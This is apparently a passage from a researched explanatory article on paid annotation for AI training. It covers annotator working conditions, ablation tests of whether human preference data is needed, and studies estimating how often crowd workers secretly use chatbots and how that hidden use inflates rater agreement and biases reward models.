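Google's raters also had poor job security. According to the workers, GlobalLogic grew from 25 super raters in 2023 to almost 2,000, and then layoffs in 2025 cut its raters of both kinds to about 1,500.

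Some people still value the work. Katya found working with the models interesting and said the first project felt like having a real job. One of Google's raters enjoyed learning how the AI was built and helping it give better answers, until the deadlines tightened. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that data workers value flexible and accessible work.

### What annotators say about being needed

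Annotators know their working conditions firsthand but can rarely see how their work affects a model. Mercor's managers refer to the customer only as "the client". A Google rater said she had no idea where her ratings went or how anyone used them. Annotators' testimony is therefore much stronger evidence about pay than about whether AI developers need their work.

Many annotators expect their work to make people less necessary. In the union survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other workers' jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. A screenwriter in the Verge and New York Magazine investigation recalled an Emmy-winning documentary director saying that someone had handed them a shovel to dig their own grave. If these workers are right, their data is useful to developers now but will later reduce demand for people like them, at least in the occupations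 it covers. Foody's forecast that demand will compound would then depend on developers constantly finding new kinds of work to teach AI. He points out that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with tasks that nobody has yet tested a model on.

Workers who write "stumpers", requests meant to make a model fail, have a better view of what models still can't do. According to 凤凰网, models that might pass an advanced physics exam still told people to change trains between two lines that never meet. But finding such failures takes time and imagination. A retail specialist who tried to stump models by requesting an inventory dashboard said it sounded easy but was really hard. Her time limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and she ended up asking chatbots how to stump them. It is unclear from her account how much of the difficulty came from better models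 and how much from shorter deadlines. If experts need longer to find each error, the same data will cost developers more.

### What spending can prove

A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on human data evidently expects it to pay off. It could be wrong, or buying because it fears falling behind competitors that buy it. Most of the reported spending could also be for rubrics, environments and tests, which wouldn't be evidence that preference data is indispensable.

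To find out, a developer would have to run an ablation, training the same model with and without one ingredient and comparing the results. To learn whether *human* preferences are necessary, it would also have to train a version on AI preferences that cost the same, as Banerjee and colleagues did with small models. People who had labeled none of the training data could then judge all three versions.

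Some buyers already run part of this test. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to run ablations, and that they blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be bad. A later 虎嗅网 article adds that buyers test suppliers one by one and permanently exclude the bad ones. Such tests can show that a supplier's data improves a model, but the buyer would also have to try an AI-made substitute to show that the improvement required people.

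In Mercor's own published test, an open Qwen model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29% after the company trained it on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists, EconoTimes reports. The test compares the model before and after training, so it also doesn't show how much the model would have gained from 1,928 tasks written by another AI.

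## How much of the feedback sold as human is made with AI?

Comparing human data with AI-made data assumes that people made the human data, but an annotator can use a chatbot without the buyer noticing. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in the preference data that firms sell. Among people doing other paid tasks online, estimates of chatbot use range from about 1% to more than 80%, depending largely on the platform and the task.

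### Medical summaries on Mechanical Turk

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. Around the start of June 2023, 44 workers supplied 46 usable summaries. The researchers chose this task because it takes a person a lot of work but is easy for a chatbot. The task came from an earlier study of how people lose information when they retell it, and a chatbot's summary would be useless for that purpose.

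General-purpose AI detectors did badly on these texts. One detected only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained a classifier for this task alone, using 320 ChatGPT summaries and a set of human texts that included 128 summaries from the earlier study. It correctly classified 99% of the examples held back from training.

The classifier gives each summary a probability that AI wrote it, so the estimated share of AI-written summaries depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries count as AI-written, or 46% (95% confidence interval 31% to 61%). With a cutoff of 98%, 15 do, or 33% (20% to 45%).

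The task page also logged keystrokes and pasting. Workers had typed only five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. This is a weak check, because a detector that wrongly flagged 40% of human work would still label all five correctly about 8% of the time. The pasted summaries are more informative. Some workers had only pasted parts of the original abstract, which takes no AI. But of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, the classifier attributed 10 to AI.

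In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific that July and estimated that about a third had used AI. They then divided 720 workers among nine conditions, which combined three sets of instructions (no request, an indirect request for the worker's own words, and a direct request not to use AI) with three versions of the page (ordinary, with the text shown as an image, and with copying and pasting disabled). Estimated use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when workers were directly asked not to use AI and saw the text as an image. Only 11 of the 31 people whom the team's strictest tests had identified as using AI admitted it.

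The AI-assisted summaries were better at keeping the key terms that researchers had marked in the abstracts, retaining 40% of them compared with 31% for the others. They were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of shared wording, compared with 27.1%. They might satisfy a customer who wanted good summaries, but they would be unsuitable for one who wanted to know how people summarize.

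### From summaries to ratings

Those experiments used 2023 chatbots and tested writing, whereas preference data consists of choices. Asking a chatbot saves an annotator less effort when picking A or B than when writing 100 words, although reading two long answers properly is also work.

More recent evidence covers both kinds of task. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the histories by time to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026 and used an AI model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. By this measure, workers used ChatGPT in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 1.3%), with no detectable rise over the period. More than two-thirds of the workers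 had used it for a task at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

About 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 55% involved something subjective, such as a preference or an evaluation, so people use AI for judgments as well as writing. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions. This included all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and whose instructions had clearly banned AI. Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended answers.

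The 1% could be too low, because three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots whose histories the researchers didn't collect. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user. Applying it to data-labeling firms is even riskier, because AI use was more common in tasks that took longer and paid more, and firms such as Mercor sell expert work of that kind.

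The platform matters at least as much as the task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025. Based on pasting patterns and workers' own admissions, they suspected that 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk had used AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

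Suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice questions in the survey differently from everyone else. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private places such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether a chatbot had chosen these answers or the workers had clicked without reading, and a customer paying for considered opinions would not want either.

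AI programs that complete whole surveys by themselves seem to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The lead author, who works for Prolific, thinks even the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were much worse than a chatbot's. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to collaborate on the study, pointed to Prolific's financial interest in the result and said outsiders can't verify it without access to the company's detector.

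Some buyers keep answers they believe AI wrote. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid online workers for written answers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed AI had written. Just over half of the 44 excluded such answers, but six people kept them without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

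### Dismissals at OpenAI's suppliers

The evidence from commercial annotation consists of testimony and leaked documents. Cox (2026) followed up the Project Lily story in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* by interviewing three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of the contractors said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what looked like a termination letter, which cited problems with the work's "authenticity".

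Two of the contractors Cox spoke to worked for Mercor. The company said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Contractors who review others' work may not use AI either, even to check grammar or translate. Their instructions also ban AI detectors as unreliable and require them to judge the overall pattern of the work.

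The dismissals show that the ban is enforced, but not how many people break it unnoticed. Reviewers who rely on their impressions probably also accuse some innocent people.

Scale AI had a similar problem earlier. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarizes an Inc. magazine investigation into a Scale program meant to provide Google with expert data. Internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024 listed "GPT-generated thought processes" among the spam contractors submitted, and supervisors were advised to check entries with an AI detector. Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before data reached customers.

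A firm may check the qualifications of the person who opened an account and still not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, including an advertisement that shows a dashboard from Scale's platform Outlier.

### How agreement can rise as human content falls

Preference data is particularly hard to check because it usually has no correct answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that two annotators can legitimately prefer different responses. A common substitute is to measure how often raters agree, but hidden AI use can inflate that figure.

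Suppose a firm sells 10,000 comparisons, and its raters secretly pass 30% of them to the same AI model. If the model agrees with a rater 70% of the time, about 900 of its 3,000 labels will differ from what the rater would have chosen.

Now suppose the firm has a second group of raters label the same comparisons, and they also pass 30% to that model. In this example, two people agree 70% of the time, which is realistic. InstructGPT's contractors agreed slightly more often, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a figure of 63% for Anthropic's annotators. The result below assumes that the two groups choose independently which comparisons to pass on, and that the model always gives the same answer to the same comparison.

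| Source of the two labels | Share of comparisons | Chance of agreement | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 49% | 70% | 34.3% |
| One person and the model | 42% | 70% | 29.4% |
| The model both times | 9% | 100% | 9.0% |
| All comparisons | 100% | | 72.7% |

Measured agreement rises from 70% to 72.7%. It would rise to 80.8% if the raters passed 60% of the comparisons to AI, and to 100% if they passed all of them. A manager who saw only these numbers might think the raters were becoming more careful.

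Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested whether cheating labelers can be caught by scoring how often each labeler agrees with the others. They took 10,461 comparisons labeled by people and replaced some of the labelers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. On average, an honest labeler outscored a cheat only 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the worst tenth of trials, the figure was 40% or lower, meaning cheats tended to score higher than honest labelers.

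A better method first collects GPT-4's own labels, then credits raters only for agreement that those labels don't explain. This raised the average to 85%. How well it would work on real annotators using today's models is unknown.

Firms usually deal with unreliable judgments by buying more labels per comparison, but this works less well when labelers make the same errors. If two people agree 70% of the time and all comparisons are equally hard, each person picks the more popular answer about 82% of the time. A majority vote among nine people picks it almost 99% of the time, because they make errors on different comparisons. Nine copies of an AI model that picks it 82% of the time still pick it only 82% of the time. If 30% of the nine votes secretly come from that model, the majority's error rate rises from 1.4% to 6.3%.

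Developers often collect only one label per comparison and let the reward model average over many similar comparisons, which also largely cancels out scattered errors. But if the AI model favors longer answers, as some AI judges seem to, its errors all push the scores in the same direction, and the reward model learns that bias as if it were a human preference.

Hidden AI labels would also weaken a correction that Xia and colleagues proposed for biased AI feedback. Their method compares AI labels with a human reference set. If 30% of the reference labels actually came from the same AI model, those labels would show no difference between human and AI judgment, and the correction would remove only about 70% of the bias.

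### AI help that firms allow

Some projects permit AI help or build it in. The guidelines for the human annotators behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* discussed using language models, and its developers removed those passages when they reused the guidelines for AI judges. When such help is hidden, the buyer gets a false description of the data and can't take the help into account.

Even when AI assistance is disclosed, though, it can change annotators' judgments. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 annotators for subjective labeling tasks and showed some of them suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and people followed them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. AI models tested against the AI-assisted labels scored significantly higher, because those labels were closer to the models'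 own answers.

A firm that has an AI model grade its annotators' work could get a similar result without showing them any suggestions. If annotators lose work because of low grades, they have a reason to learn which answers get high grades and choose those over the ones they prefer.

### What proof of human origin is worth

Firms sell feedback partly on the claim that it comes from humans. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* notes that Prolific has advertised "100% human, ID-checked participants". An identity check can confirm that a real person holds the account, but not that this person made each judgment.

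Hidden AI use also makes customers overpay. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, the customer in the example above pays $3,900 for 3,000 labels that it could have generated itself for $30 to $60.

The firms could reply that contamination makes data they can prove to be human scarcer and therefore more valuable. That is true only if people's judgments contain something useful that an AI model's don't, and Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that they do. GPT-4's labels were at first more closely related to people's labels than two experts' labels were to each other. But after the researchers accounted for what a second set of GPT-4 labels could predict, the human labels had more in common with each other than with GPT-4's. The human labels contained some information about which answers were better that GPT-4 had missed, and hidden AI use would remove it.

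AI-made labels sold as human matter a great deal when the data is used to test whether people like a model's answers, since they could raise the model's score without making anyone happier with it. They matter less when annotators are only applying a developer's written rules, which an AI model may do just as well. If a model trained on contaminated data turned out as good as one trained on verified human data, that would be evidence against paying extra for human labels.

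Checking that feedback is human may be more practical than the poor record of AI detectors suggests. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, removing the 21 heaviest AI users would have cut the share of AI-assisted submissions from 1.0% to 0.4%. Data-labeling firms may be better placed than open marketplaces to find such people. A firm that employs the same contractors for months can check their work across many tasks, which is harder for a customer who hires strangers for five minutes.

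Proof of human origin still wouldn't guarantee good data. A contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Banning AI can also have drawbacks. In the Prolific experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, a direct request not to use AI reduced the number of key terms in summaries that the classifier judged to be human-written. A firm that wants to charge more for verified human data would therefore need to show that its annotators judge carefully and for themselves. It could start by publishing how many labels it audits and how many fail, figures that Mercor's statement to Cox did not include.
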